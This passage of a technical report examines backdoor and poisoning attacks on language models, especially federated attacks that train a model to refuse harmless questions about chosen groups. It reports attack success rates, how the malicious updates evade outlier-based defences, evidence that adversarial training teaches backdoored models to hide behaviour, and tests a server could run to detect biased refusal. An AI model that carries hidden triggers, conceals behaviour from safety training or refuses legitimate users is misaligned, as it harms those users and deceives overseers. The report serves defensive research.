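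In experiments on models trained by a single party, further training has had mixed success against backdoors. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who planted backdoors in language models and found that they survived standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, the method the server uses. Adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, taught the models to hide it better. However, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which sufficiently aggressive fine-tuning weakened backdoors in some settings. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) reports that existing backdoors for harmful requests are vulnerable to renewed safety training, and presents one designed to persist.

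*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* found that a model can still recognise a backdoor trigger after a repair has stopped it from acting on the trigger. A low attack success rate after the repair therefore does not guarantee that the behaviour would not return if training continued.

### Teaching a model to refuse harmless questions

Induced refusal needs no special trigger, because the targeted group or topic itself causes it. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh placed attackers in a ten-client Llama 2 federation. The attackers targeted questions about men or the Democratic Party, and questions from gamers or lawyers. With 10% of clients malicious, the model refused 58.75% of the targeted questions on average, and fewer than 10% of questions on other harmless topics. Attackers who also altered their local training objective raised the targeted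 refusal rate to 66.25%.

With two malicious clients in ten and the Democratic Party as the target, the model refused 95% of targeted questions, but the usual scores barely changed. Its MD-Judge score was 92.5, compared with 95 without an attack, and its MT-1 score was 4.20, compared with 4.23. The MD-Judge score covered only harmful prompts, which the model was supposed to refuse. With Multi-Krum, FreqFed and two other defences, the model still refused 91–94% of targeted questions.

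Al Mamun and colleagues argue that refusal is hard to detect because it is a small change for a model that already knows how to refuse. They measure the change by how far the distribution of the model's answers has to move. To raise the probability of refusing from p to α, the minimum is

D = α log(α/p) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − p))

Raising the refusal rate from 2% to 60% gives D = 1.7, while raising the rate of a new kind of answer from 0.01% to 60% gives at least 4.9. Consistent with this argument, the refusal attackers' updates were closer to the previous global model than the honest clients' updates were. Rules that look for outliers would therefore tend to accept the attackers' updates.

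### Why more refusal training is the wrong remedy

A model that refuses to answer questions about men can still fit the aligned data perfectly. Training penalises these refusals only through the normal data, and only if that data contains questions similar to the targeted ones.

A general defence dataset may contain very few normal examples that concern the targeted group. If 500 of the server's 1,000 examples are normal data and 1% of those concern the group, the server has five such examples, and training on each eight times gives 40 sample passes. One malicious client in the federated experiment trained on each of its 500 examples 300 times, for a total of 150,000 passes. Averaging with nine honest clients reduces this to the equivalent of about 15,000. The honest clients' ordinary instructions did not prevent the attack either, although the attacker was still training alongside them and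 would not be during a repair.

Normal data about the targeted group should work better, because each answered question makes a refusal less likely. The server could include the same question about several groups, so that the model learns to answer regardless of which group the question names. This seems to be untested. An outside model should write the answers, as at Level 2, because at Level 3 the merged model might refuse many of the targeted questions.

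Al Mamun and colleagues expect that fine-tuning by the server may partly limit the attack, but they did not test this in a federation. In a single-party test, they took a Llama 2 model that refused 88–93% of targeted questions and fine-tuned it on 1,000 instructions about cricket. After 150 passes through the data, it still refused 27% of questions about men, 26% about the Democratic Party, 20% from lawyers and 19% from gamers.

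This is only indirect evidence about the repair, because the cricket data contained no safety examples and the model was not merged from several clients' updates. Safety data might leave more of the refusals in place, because it trains the model to refuse, while normal data on the right topics might remove them faster. The training was also about 19 times as long as the server's repair, if the repair used a batch size of 16.

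Another of their experiments did include safety data. They fine-tuned a poisoned Llama model for 50 passes on 10,000 medical conversations together with safety examples. The resulting medical assistant still refused 23% of questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian, but very few of the same questions from other patients.

### What the server would have to measure

To look for a backdoor, the server can ask the model the same questions with and without a possible trigger and compare the answers. This is feasible for triggers the server can guess, such as common opening words, standard phrases in medical records or typical comments in program code, but not for arbitrary ones. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses triggers of three random words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives a trillion such sequences, and testing them all at 1,000 per second would take about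 32 years. To examine a possible way around this search, the paper removes one known backdoor from a model that has eight and measures the effect on the others.

Hidden triggers are much easier to find with access to the training data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, a language model acting as an auditor identified the trigger partly because it appeared in about half of 12,000 training examples. A federated server doesn't have its clients' training data. It could ask clients to search their data and report suspicious strings, but malicious clients would report nothing.

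Induced refusal is easier to test for, because the server can list groups and topics without knowing which one the attacker chose. Al Mamun and colleagues asked 100 harmless questions about the targeted group, then the same 100 with another group in its place. They searched the answers for refusal phrases and had GPT-4 check that each apparent refusal did not go on to give the information. The difference between the two refusal rates measures the bias. An overall refusal rate could hide this bias. If 2% of the test questions concern the targeted group and the model refuses 58.75% of them, those refusals add only about 1.2 percentage points to the overall rate.

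The test can be small. With 20 questions per group, the standard error of the difference between refusal rates of 59% and 10% is about 13 points, so a gap of 49 points would stand out, and 4,000 answers would cover 200 groups. Detecting the gap that remains after a partial repair takes more questions. For rates of 23% and 2%, the standard error is about 10 points with 20 questions per group and 4 points with 100.

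The questions should also match how people will use the model. Some should state who the user is, since the attack on lawyers and gamers depended on who was asking. Others should test the finished application, where the person affected by a refusal may not see it. Al Mamun and colleagues simulated a recruitment tool built on a poisoned model. The model refused to summarise some résumés from Stanford graduates, which led the tool to reject 27% of the Stanford résumés. The tool rejected 2% of the same résumés when they named a different university.
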